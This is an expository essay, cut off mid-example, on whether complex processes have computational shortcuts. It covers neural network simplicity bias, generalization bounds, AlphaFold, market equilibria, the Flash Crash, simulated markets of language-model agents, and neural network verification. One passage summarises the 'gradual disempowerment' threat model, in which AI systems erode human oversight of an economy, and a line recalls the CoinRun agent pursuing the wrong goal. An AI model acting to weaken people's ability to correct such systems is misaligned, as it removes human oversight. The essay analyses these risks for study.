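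The argument fits machines and companies better than neural networks, because training adjusts all of a network's weights together and never sets aside a finished part. Another of Simon's examples is closer to training. A safe with ten dials of 100 settings each takes an average of fifty billion billion tries to open, but only 500 if each dial clicks at the right setting. Training also uses feedback on which way to move each weight. Unlike the dials, however, the weights can't be set independently, because the best value of one depends on the others. So feedback can explain how training finds a good network among so many possible ones, but it doesn't imply that the network divides into separate parts.

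### Simple laws in the data

Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued in 2017 that neural networks work well partly because their data come from a world with simple laws. In physics, the basic formulas multiply only a few quantities together, things mostly affect their neighbours, and the same law applies everywhere.

These properties greatly reduce what a network has to learn. A formula with a term for every pair of pixels in a million-pixel image has about 500 billion coefficients. If each pixel interacts only with itself and its immediate neighbours, the formula needs about three million. If the same rule also applies across the whole image, it needs only three.

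But Rule 30 has all of these properties. Its formula, p + q + r + qr, never multiplies more than two cells, each cell depends only on its neighbours, and the rule is the same everywhere. A simple law is easy to learn, but finding its consequences may still take a lot of computation. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a network trained on rows of 32 cells learned to apply one step of Rule 110 without errors, even on longer rows. The network can therefore run the automaton perfectly, but only one step at a time, as the rule does.

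### A preference for simple functions

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in a huge number of ways, most of which would fail on new examples. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues proposed that networks generalise because they have a built-in bias towards simple functions. When they chose a network's weights at random, the probability of getting a particular function fell exponentially with the function's complexity.

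In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the strength of the networks' bias toward simple functions. Each network took seven binary digits and answered 0 or 1, so there were 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. The researchers measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of its 128 answers. They found that drawing the starting weights from a wider range weakened the bias.

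They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than guessing. When the target function was simple, networks with the stronger preference made significantly fewer mistakes than those with the weaker one. Both did badly when the target was very complex.

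Even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but that wasn't enough, because the number of functions doubles with every extra bit of complexity. If each extra bit also halves a function's probability, the two effects cancel and the network has a fair chance of finding a simple function. But if each bit divides the probability by only 1.5, functions with 100 more bits of complexity are, as a group, about three trillion times as likely as the simpler ones.

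The earlier preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), reports a similar pattern for networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. It also cautions that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from preferences other than simplicity.

This is the most direct evidence that training favours orderly functions. The compression method looks for repetition, so it would rate the middle column of Rule 30 as complex, even though a short program generates it. Favouring functions that this method rates as simple therefore means favouring visible regularity, which is closer to having a shortcut than a short description is. However, each of these functions has only 128 answers, which can all be stored in a table, so the experiment can't show whether a long run of a large model has a shortcut.

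The simplest function that fits the data may also be the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that an easy solution to a hard problem probably relies on superficial features that happen to work in training. "Shortcut" here means such a feature, not a way to save computation. The CoinRun agent that ran right instead of looking for the coin is an example.

### What compression guarantees

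Compressibility can also guarantee that a model will do well on new data. In the simplest version, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error rate ≤ training error rate + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where L is the length of the model's description in bits and m is the number of independent training examples. A bad model can do well on the training examples by luck. But there are few short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them belongs to a bad model that got lucky.

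Suppose we train a model with a 10,000-bit description on a million examples. With 99% confidence, its true error rate is at most 5.9 percentage points above its training error rate. If the description takes ten million bits, the limit on that gap rises above 100 percentage points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

Every such guarantee for a language model was worthless in this way until *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave useful ones for several models, the largest of which had more than 800 million weights. These guarantees counted each document as one example, which left so few examples that the models had to be compressed until they wrote ungrammatical text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) found a way to count every token instead. Their method guaranteed that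 a version of Meta's LLaMA 2 with seven billion weights, stored at two bits each, needs at most 4.28 bits on average to encode the next token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The guarantee covers new continuations of the passages in the data, but not new passages.

Newer guarantees on generalization improve as models grow. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues showed this for the Pythia family of open models in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). Qiu and colleagues got stronger guarantees from their student-and-teacher descriptions than they would have by storing each weight in four bits with no loss of accuracy. They also found that larger models have shorter descriptions than smaller ones at the same performance, because a larger model learns more from each piece of text.

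The theorem shows that a compressible model that fits its data will generalise, but people sometimes misread these results as meaning that a model must be compressible to generalise. The model with a million random exceptions, from the discussion of Rao's theorem, would generalise almost perfectly even though its shortest description is very long. The theorem also does not explain why trained models are so compressible, which Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge their analysis leaves open.

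For the question of shortcuts, the main limitation is that L measures only length and ignores running time.

### Smaller networks that are no easier to read

Engineers can shrink networks with little loss of performance. Pruning deletes weights, quantisation stores each weight less precisely, and distillation trains one network to imitate another, often larger one. In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that some small image-recognition networks could do without at least 80% of their weights. Networks usually store each weight in 16 or 32 bits during training, but Qiu and colleagues report that the best quantisation methods now use four bits or fewer with only a minor loss. Some networks allow only three values per weight, which takes about 1.58 bits.

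Lotfi and colleagues trained small language models on number sequences, some generated by short formulas and others random. As they quantised the models, storing the weights more and more coarsely, the models forgot the random sequences much sooner than the patterned ones. Patterns evidently take up less of a network's capacity than arbitrary facts do.

A pruned or distilled network that has a tenth of the weights and gives nearly the same answers is a real shortcut, because it saves about nine-tenths of the computation. But it explains nothing by itself. Seven billion weights fill about 1.75 gigabytes even at two bits each, and researchers who study the smaller network are still left with unexplained residuals. The most compact descriptions are even less readable, since recovering a network from Qiu and colleagues' list of picks requires training it again.

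### Predicting a protein's shape without folding it

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, is the best-known case of a network finding a shortcut that people had missed. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. A simulation of the folding moves every atom forward about two femtoseconds at a time, so simulating a protein that folds in a thousandth of a second takes around 500 billion steps.

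AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape without simulating these steps. It compares the protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often comes with a compensating mutation in the other, so amino acids that change together are probably close together. The network combines these clues with patterns it learned from more than 100,000 known structures, and usually produces a shape within minutes. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error was about the width of an atom. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

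The proteins in living things are a small and unusually predictable sample of all possible amino-acid chains. Natural selection favours proteins that fold quickly and reliably, because a cell can't use one that doesn't, and this removes many of the hard cases. Before this shortcut was found, one could reasonably have guessed that none existed, because computer scientists had proved in 1998 that finding a chain's lowest-energy shape is NP-hard, even in a simplified model where the chain lies on a grid. That result is about the hardest possible chains, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut for the proteins that evolved.

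The shortcut gives a protein's final shape but not the path the chain takes to reach it, and it is less reliable for proteins with few known relatives. Learned weather models predict large-scale weather with little computation but leave out most small motions. In both cases, researchers trained a network to answer a question and found from its success that the question was reducible, but that success alone did not explain why.

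### Wolfram on training and evolution

Wolfram accepts that learned systems find shortcuts, but doubts that people will be able to understand how they work. In a 2023 article about ChatGPT, he concluded that writing an essay takes less computation than people had thought, because a network with a fixed number of layers can do it one token at a time. He took this as a sign that language follows simpler laws than anyone had identified.

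More generally, Wolfram argues in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that can be worked out with little effort. He says that brains and neural networks rely on these pockets, and that ordinary words name some of them. Today's networks, he adds, can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", most with no word in any human language, but he leaves open whether these are useful beyond their particular place in the network. He also thinks that some of the computation in both brains and networks is still irreducible.

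His 2024 minimal models of machine learning were meant to illustrate this. He replaced the usual network with a grid of simple rules, like a cellular automaton whose rule can differ from cell to cell. A program made random changes to the rules and kept those that did not make the results worse. The grids learned to perform simple tasks, but he could find no recognisable mechanism in most of the solutions. He concluded that training picks out pieces of complicated behaviour that happen to fit together and do the job, rather than designing a mechanism.

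These two positions are compatible, because a network can be a shortcut for predicting text even if there is no shortcut for predicting the network itself. The second position has weaker support, because failing to recognise a mechanism doesn't show that there isn't one. The network that did modular addition also looked like an arbitrary collection of units until Nanda and colleagues found the circles. Random changes to a grid of rules may also produce messier solutions than ordinary training, which adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error.

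In a 2025 essay on evolution, Wolfram reported that programs evolved for a simple purpose tend to behave in more regular, machine-like ways than arbitrary programs do. In *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful* (2026), he describes irreducibility as the "raw material" on which adaptive evolution acts, and argues that biological variety arises as the two interact. He presents this as an abstract framework rather than a model of any particular organism, so it doesn't show how orderly real organisms are.

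A plausible reason for the order is that a selected system has to work under varied conditions, so its results can't depend on every small detail. But selection imposes order only on the features being selected for. For example, a cell needs a protein to end up in the right shape, but many paths to that shape may work equally well. A selected system should therefore be most reducible for questions about what it was selected to do.

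### Where learning fails, and where engineers want it to

Networks do much worse on systems that nobody selected. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram trained a network with 59 layers and about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. The network was given the first half of each pattern and had to predict the rest. It usually predicted simple behaviour correctly, but when the behaviour was complicated, the network got the general appearance right and the details wrong. More training helped, though the improvement seemed to be levelling off.

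Like the language models' failure on Rule 30, this doesn't show that no shortcut exists, because networks also fail at problems known to be easy. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) reports that networks have trouble learning an automaton in which each cell's next state depends on only nine cells.

Engineers sometimes make systems unpredictable on purpose. In cryptography, a pseudorandom generator turns a short secret number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. As Finzi and colleagues explain in their work on epiplexity, no program running in a reasonable time should be able to tell the sequence from true randomness. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on them. The sequence is unpredictable to people who don't know the seed, but the generator is not necessarily irreducible, because anyone who knows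 the seed can produce the sequence quickly.

Time-lock puzzles, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996, are much closer to Wolfram's idea. The solver starts with a known number, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large number N, and repeats this perhaps a billion times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers hardly help. Nobody knows a substantially faster method for someone who has only N.

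The person who made the puzzle does have a shortcut, because only they know the two primes whose product is N. With N = 77, for example, the primes are 7 and 11, and (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴. Euler's theorem allows us to replace the exponent with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4, so the answer modulo 77 is 2⁴ = 16. For a billion squarings of a number modulo a much larger N, the same method reduces the work to a few thousand multiplications at most. As far as anyone knows, the process is reducible only for someone who knows the primes.

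Competition can also push systems to become unpredictable, even when no one designs them to be. A poker player whose bets are easy to predict loses money, and so does a trader whose next order is obvious to competitors. Selection may therefore remove the regularities that would make competing systems easy to predict.

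## Would an economy run by AI systems have no shortcut?

Competition can make individual traders hard to predict, but an economy as a whole may still have shortcuts. Economists argued about this long before AI systems could trade. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek pointed out that nobody has all the knowledge an economy depends on. He described it as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people (quoted in Gintis, *The Dynamics of Pure Market Exchange*). Like a weather forecaster, anyone calculating what a market will do would therefore lack its exact starting state, however fast their computer was.

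### Computing an equilibrium

Even with all this knowledge, the calculation might take too long. Economists often predict that a market will reach an equilibrium. In game theory, players are in a Nash equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibrium of rock, paper, scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and moves has such an equilibrium, but his proof gives no fast way to find one.

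Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005) proved in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended this to two players. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution. A typical one gives a short rule that links a huge number of points into one-way paths, along with the starting point of one path. The task is to find any other point where a path starts or ends. Following the given path always works, but it may pass through exponentially many points. A fast method for finding Nash equilibria would solve every problem in PPAD quickly. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but proving that none exists would also prove that P differs from NP.

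Equilibrium prices can be just as hard to find. *Can Markets Compute Equilibria?*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, gives the example of an economy in which people want goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The fastest known methods for computing the prices take time that grows exponentially with the number of goods. But Kamal Jain found a fast method for markets in which each extra unit of a good is always worth the same to a given person.

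These results cast more doubt on equilibrium as an explanation than on forecasting in general. Daskalakis and colleagues concluded that players in some games would take prohibitively long to reach an equilibrium. If computers can't find it, real traders probably haven't either, so a forecast that assumed they had would be wrong even if someone could compute it. The results also concern the hardest cases. In simulations reported in *The Complexity of Coordination*, simple agents who interacted with their neighbours on a network reached an equilibrium in reasonable time.

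Robert Axtell, one of the modellers of Long House Valley, thinks markets need much less computation than an imaginary auctioneer would need to set every price centrally. In *The Complexity of Exchange*, Axtell (2005) considers the auctioneer implausible because computing the prices would take so long. Axtell compares this with a market in which small groups of people meet, trade and separate, a process that always settles down. An earlier version, Axtell (1999), describes such trading as a massively parallel computation. The trading leads to an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

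The order of the trades determines which of many such outcomes the economy reaches. Suppose the owner of a bicycle values it at $20, Ann values it at $50 and Bob at $60, and every sale takes place at the midpoint between the two people's values. If the owner meets Bob first, Bob pays $40, and each of them gains $20. If the owner meets Ann first, she pays $35 and later sells the bicycle to Bob for $55. The owner then gains $15, Ann $20 and Bob $5. Bob ends up with the bicycle and the total gain is $40 either way, so one can predict both without following the trades, but predicting how the gain is divided requires knowing the order in which people met.

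### Learning that never settles

Traders also learn from each other, and this can prevent a market from settling at all. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players, Alice and Bob, who each had 50 possible moves. They drew the payoff for every pair of moves at random and then kept it fixed. Each player gave every move a score Q and updated it after each step:

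new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy.

The player then chose each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), so moves that had done well became more common. The number α sets how fast players forget, and β sets how strongly they favour high scores. In the main simulations β was 0.01, so a move with a score 100 points higher than another's was about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

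The outcome depended mainly on how far the players' interests conflicted and how long they remembered. Their strategies usually settled down when one player's gain was the other's loss and both forgot quickly. When their payoffs were unrelated and their memories long, the strategies usually cycled or became chaotic. In the most complicated case shown, a move could be very likely for a while and then have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷².

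Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that the range of conditions under which learning settles into a stable outcome shrinks to nothing as the number of players grows. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found that chaos can also occur with only two players and two moves each, but acknowledges that real players may not learn in this way.

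Galla and Farmer conjecture that some games are impossible to learn by any method that relies on past data, because play varies in too many independent ways for a similar situation to recur. Learned weather models now forecast well from past records, though people once made a similar argument against doing so. The games' random payoffs also leave out the rules and customs that give real markets structure. Even the chaotic games had one regular pattern, with large changes in payoffs coming in bursts separated by quiet periods, as in financial markets.

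### Orderly results from random traders

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder showed how much order a market's rules can produce by themselves. They replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both name prices and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. The programs had no goals or memory and did not learn. Their only restriction was that buyers could not pay more than a good was worth to them and sellers could not accept less than it cost them. With this rule, the programs achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade, about as much as people did.

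The budget rule guarantees that no one trades at a loss. It also makes the best trades likely to happen first. A seller whose cost is $9 can only make offers above $9, so sellers with lower costs will usually find a buyer sooner. An observer can therefore use the rules and the list of costs and values to predict the total gain from trade, without simulating the bids.

This shortcut doesn't work for every question about the market. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that prices among such traders can stay far from equilibrium when supply and demand are lopsided. The programs also traded goods whose value to them was fixed in advance, whereas a share's value to a buyer today depends partly on what others will pay for it tomorrow.

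### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of them in the next fifteen. No news explained it. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to one cent within three minutes, then recovered to $39.51 a minute later. Investigators could study electronic records of the orders and trades, so the crash is a good test of how well complete records can explain an event.

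The staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account that autumn. The passages TraderPlanet quotes start with a mutual fund company that began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m., when prices were already unusually volatile. An E-mini is a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to make up 9% of trading volume, regardless of price.

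High-frequency traders, whose programs can buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then resold them to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official term for this, a "hot potato" effect. In one 14-second period, the traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The selling program wrongly treated the high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. If volume rose from 10,000 to 30,000 contracts a minute, for instance, the program would raise its own sales from 900 to 2,700, even if no new buyers had arrived.

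At 2:45:28 the exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price started to recover almost immediately. But many individual shares kept falling because the firms that normally bought them had withdrawn.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2011), in *The Flash Crash*, used records that linked trades to accounts. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), they concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, emphasise that US shares trade on many separate exchanges. Some firms normally keep prices aligned by buying a share where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. When these firms stopped, sellers on each exchange could find only the buyers on that exchange. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the shares whose prices first diverged across exchanges were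 also the first to crash. This fits the theory, but a common factor could have caused both the divergence and the crash.

In 2015, the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice called spoofing. In *The Flash Crash* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin tested this claim with order records accurate to a thousandth of a second. Sell orders well above the market price had piled up in the hour before the crash, as the charges implied, but the researchers found that such orders had almost no effect on later prices on the days they studied. They concluded that Sarao's orders probably did not cause the crash and that the official account was consistent with the data.

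Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, but his plea did not settle whether the crash would have happened without him.

The records did establish the order of events to within a fraction of a second, and they ruled out some simple explanations. For example, heavy message traffic was not enough to cause a crash, because 9 August 2011 had even heavier traffic and a similar fall in prices during the same hour, but no sudden collapse. The records explained the recovery less well. Aldrich and colleagues found that price reports for a major share fund had become increasingly late as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports started to be marked as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The five-second pause came at almost the same moment, so the pause, the marking or both could have ended the crash.

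Investigators mainly lacked the traders' programs. They had the equivalent of Rule 30's cells without its rule. They could see that a program had withdrawn its orders, but not what would have kept it from doing so. Aldrich and colleagues therefore couldn't rule out that some programs had reacted to Sarao's orders. They built a simulation in which a large sale could cause such a crash, but acknowledged that other explanations were possible. The simulation's more general result was that the risk of another crash depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up the available orders to slower ones who trade on what a share is worth.

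### Markets of AI agents

Researchers can rerun a market of AI agents many times from the same starting conditions, which nobody could do with the Flash Crash. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, did this with 15 language models. Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds, earning more the closer they came. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 per round and the interest rate was 5%, so it was worth 3/0.05 = 60. The program set each price by the formula

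price now = (average forecast for the next round + 3) / 1.05.

If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 100, it is about 98, so high forecasts nearly fulfil themselves.

When all six agents used the same model, four models formed a bubble (a price that stayed above 300 for at least three rounds) in every run, ten never did, and only one varied between runs. Saxena and colleagues then combined six different models, two of which always formed bubbles on their own. They ran this market 50 times, changing only the random seed, and bubbles formed in about half of the runs. In 12% of the runs, the turbulence came mainly in the second half, after a fairly calm start.

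The mixture was less predictable partly because the models adapted. Google's Gemini-3-Flash always forecast 60 in a market of its own copies. With five agents that followed price trends, it soon learned to predict them and began following trends too, which raised its earnings and made the price more volatile. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini also switched to following trends, but it dampened the price swings. Someone who had tested either model only with its own copies would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

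Even so, some features of these markets are easy to predict. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) simulated a share market with 20 agents, all copies of one model, and repeated this with a range of models. As in experiments with people, prices tended to rise after rounds in which buyers outnumbered sellers, and agents traded more when their forecasts disagreed. Bubbles were smaller when the agents' instructions discouraged particular biases and larger when they encouraged them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a market of up to 1,000 agents that reproduced the bursts of large price changes found in real markets.

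Shopping agents showed a different regularity. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by language models. A customer's agent searched for a business, asked about its prices and services, and paid for an order. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60 to 100% of cases and hardly ever the third. The customers' total benefit also fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

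One could therefore use response times alone to predict who would win most orders. But the businesses in this simulation could not learn from experience. Real businesses would notice the advantage of replying first, and once they all replied instantly, response time would no longer predict much.

In December 2025, Claude models bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, who each had a budget of $100 (*Project Deal*, 2026). The agents negotiated without human help and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two runs it randomly gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

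Individual deals varied, but on average the stronger model consistently did better, selling the same item for $2.68 more and buying it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a person's broken bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect. An observer could therefore have predicted the average price much better from the choice of model than from its user's instructions.

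All of these markets were small and simple compared with an economy. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that recorded how agents from different firms affect each other in a live market.

### What AI would change

An economy run by AI systems would differ most obviously in its speed. Weather forecasts arrive in time because computers can simulate the atmosphere faster than it changes, but a forecaster may have no such lead over an economy that itself runs on fast computers. Simulations would then finish too late, and only a real shortcut would allow a prediction. People would also have less time to intervene. The worst of the Flash Crash was over within minutes, and regulators took months to explain it.

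Many agents may also be copies of the same model. That would make an economy simpler to describe, and anyone with access to the model could test how it reacts. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. If 100 traders each misjudge a price by about $10 and their errors are independent, their average is wrong by only about $1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is wrong by about $7, and adding more traders hardly helps. It is still unclear whether AI agents will act alike. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites one simulation in which similar instructions led to correlated trading, but also US Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did.

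Agents can also react to forecasts. If a trusted forecaster announces that a share will rise from $90 to $100 tomorrow, traders will buy it today, and the rise will come early. Human traders do this too, but AI agents could read every published forecast and respond at once. An agent that always did the opposite of what was forecast, like the machine D in the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, would falsify any forecast of its actions that it could read, however much computation went into the forecast.

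Some forecasts would still be correct after they were published. In the market that Saxena and colleagues simulated, a forecast of 60 comes true if everyone believes it. Finding a forecast that stays correct after everyone has reacted to it is similar to finding an equilibrium, so it could take a lot of computation in a complicated market. A forecaster can avoid this problem by keeping the prediction secret, but a regulator who wants to warn the public has to publish it.

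### A civilisation of AIs

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, expects a "civilization of AIs" that people will not readily understand. If AIs run much of the world using irreducible computations, people will see things happen without quite knowing why, as they do with the weather. There might even be an AI equivalent of a hurricane or an ice age. Wolfram adds that nobody could prove that such AIs would never do anything crazy, but that the same is true of people in power.

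His argument assumes that the AIs' computations would be irreducible for the questions people care about. He bases this assumption on his general principle, not on evidence about economies. He also expects people to observe only overall features of the AIs' behaviour, which he thinks may follow laws much like the large-scale laws of nature. The experiments so far fit this more modest view. Nobody could predict which of the 50 mixed markets would have a bubble, but about half of them did, and a market made up of one model was usually predictable.

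Wolfram also points out that societies can make themselves easier to predict. Cars with enough computing power could weave around each other on both sides of the road, but a rule about which side to use lets people predict what will happen. The budget rule in Gode and Sunder's auction has a similar effect. The rules people choose for an AI economy will therefore partly determine how predictable it is.

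*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could also lose influence over such an economy slowly, without any sudden takeover or great leap in AI. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, customers and citizens. If AI systems take over more of these roles, people may have less power to correct an economy that no longer serves them, especially if they can't follow what it is doing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption.

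This can happen without irreducibility. In Project Deal, the weaker model's disadvantage was easy to measure, yet the people it represented didn't seem to notice. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. They could have lost money this way for years in a market whose average prices were quite predictable. People can also keep some control over a market they don't understand. The exchange's automatic five-second pause in 2010 may have stopped the fall in E-mini prices months before anyone could explain the fall.

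## What can take the place of a short explanation?

The exchange's automatic pause applied no matter what the traders' programs were doing, so people could rely on it without being able to predict the market. Even if a process has no shortcut, people may still be able to prove that it will never do certain things, check quickly that a reported result is correct, or find out which factors decided a particular case.

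### Properties that hold on every run

An invariant is a property that stays the same at every step of every run. Rule 184, a cellular automaton that serves as a simple model of traffic, has one that is easy to prove. A black cell is a car and a white cell is an empty space. At each step, a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty, and otherwise stays where it is. *Number-conserving cellular automaton rules* gives the full table:

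| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|:---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| New middle cell | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the road is a ring of eight cells, so that a car leaving on the right comes back on the left. If the first row is 11010010, the first car is blocked and the other three move, which gives 10101001. The next row is 01010101. All three rows have four cars.

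*A class of cellular automata equivalent to deterministic particle systems* proves that this always happens by adding up the rule's formula over the whole ring. A cell q with left neighbour p and right neighbour r takes the new value p − pq + qr. The product of each pair of neighbouring cells appears in the total once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so all the products cancel. This leaves the sum of the p's, which is the number of cars in the old row.

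An invariant can give useful predictions without a simulation. In a traffic model where the number of cars stays constant, a ring of 100 cells with 80 cars always has 20 empty cells. Each moving car needs its own empty cell in front of it, so at most 20 cars can move at any step, and the average speed can never exceed a quarter of a cell per step. But the invariant doesn't show where the traffic jams will be.

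Rule 184 is fairly easy to predict anyway. *Universality and Decidability of Number-Conserving Cellular Automata* covers harder cases, because it shows that some automata that conserve their total are also universal. Questions about their unlimited future can be undecidable, yet anyone can verify the invariant from the rule table. For a rule like these, with two colours and three inputs, in which an all-white row stays white, one only has to check that every entry satisfies

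f(p, q, r) = p + f(0, 0, q) − f(0, 0, p) + f(0, q, r) − f(0, p, q).

The check covers eight entries, no matter how long the row or the run is. Rule 30 fails the check at 111, where the right-hand side is 1 but the rule gives 0.

### Software designed for proof

Programmers prove invariants in the same way: they show that a property holds at the start and that no step can break it. Suppose a bank's program changes balances only by subtracting an amount from one account and adding it to another. The total then stays the same no matter how many transfers customers make or in what order.

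The proof is short only if nothing else in the program can change a balance. Engineers therefore divide programs into parts with strict limits on what each can do, so they can examine a few lines instead of the whole program. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because engineers need a proof only for the program they are writing. If they can't find a proof, they can rewrite the program.

The proof can still be much longer than the program. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The code had about 8,700 lines, and the proof about 200,000. The proof assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and it could not show that the specification met users' needs.

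### Proving properties of neural networks

Training doesn't divide a network into parts that are convenient for a proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as successful for traditionally designed systems but an open problem for neural networks.

Each problem in their competition consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. For example, a tool may have to prove that a network that reads handwritten digits gives the same answer for every image whose pixels each differ by no more than a small amount from those of a given image. There are too many such images to test one by one, so the tool has to reason about all of them together.

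The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, does this by calculating limits on each layer's output and splitting the problem into cases when the limits are too loose. Splitting helps even in a tiny network with two inputs, x and y, that both lie between 0 and 1. One unit computes x − y, another computes y − x, both replace negative values with zero, and the network outputs their sum. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their maximums gives an upper limit of 2. But only one unit can be above zero at a time. If the tool handles x ≥ y and x < y separately, it finds the true limit of 1 in both cases.

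Each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases. Fifty such units could produce 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion, so the tools depend on ruling out most of them early.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that eight teams took part that year (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025). In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The test problems included networks for aircraft collision avoidance and several image classifiers. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one.

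Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the network that people run. Many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round numbers, and rounding can change an answer that is very close to a limit. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another found a valid counterexample. In 2026 the organisers tightened the rules, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that some borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

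It is also hard to say what to prove about a language model, because nobody has a definition of a harmful answer as precise as "no pixel changes by more than this amount." It is often easier to enforce the invariant in ordinary software around the model. If an AI agent can pay bills only through a program that refuses to spend more than $100 a day, engineers can prove from that program alone that the limit holds, whatever the agent requests. This works for limits on spending or file access, but such a program can't check whether the agent's advice is good.

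### Checking a result without repeating the work

Someone who has done a long computation can often convince others of the result without making them repeat it. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, A and B, takes about n³ multiplications by the usual method. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way to check a claimed product C. The checker picks a random list of n numbers, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ, provided the random numbers come from a large enough range. For n = 10,000, the check takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

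The sumcheck protocol, which Lance Fortnow and three colleagues published in 1992, extends this idea to a much wider range of computations. A prover claims to know the total of a formula over every combination of zeros and ones, and a checker asks the prover questions. For the formula g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 6.

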